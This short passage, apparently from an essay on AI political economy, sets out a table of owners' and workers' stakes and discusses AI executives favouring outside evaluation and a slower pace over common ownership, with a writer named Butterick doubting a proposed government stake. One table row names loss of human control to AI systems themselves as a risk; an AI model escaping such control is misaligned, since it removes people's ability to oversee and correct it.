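| Restraint of competition | Owners' loss of control to faster rivals | Workers' loss of wages, and small owners' lack of a say |
| Human influence over AI systems | Loss of control to the systems themselves | The gap between people with a lot of influence and people with little |

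Owners have an obvious reason to prefer restraint and oversight to common ownership, since they would keep their title and might keep control as well. In September 2026, AI executives proposed outside evaluators and a slower pace, which would leave the companies with the same owners. Butterick mentions one partial exception, a June 2026 report that the head of an AI company had suggested the American government take a stake in the company. Butterick suspects a bailout, because the government would pay for the shares, and would rather it taxed the company.
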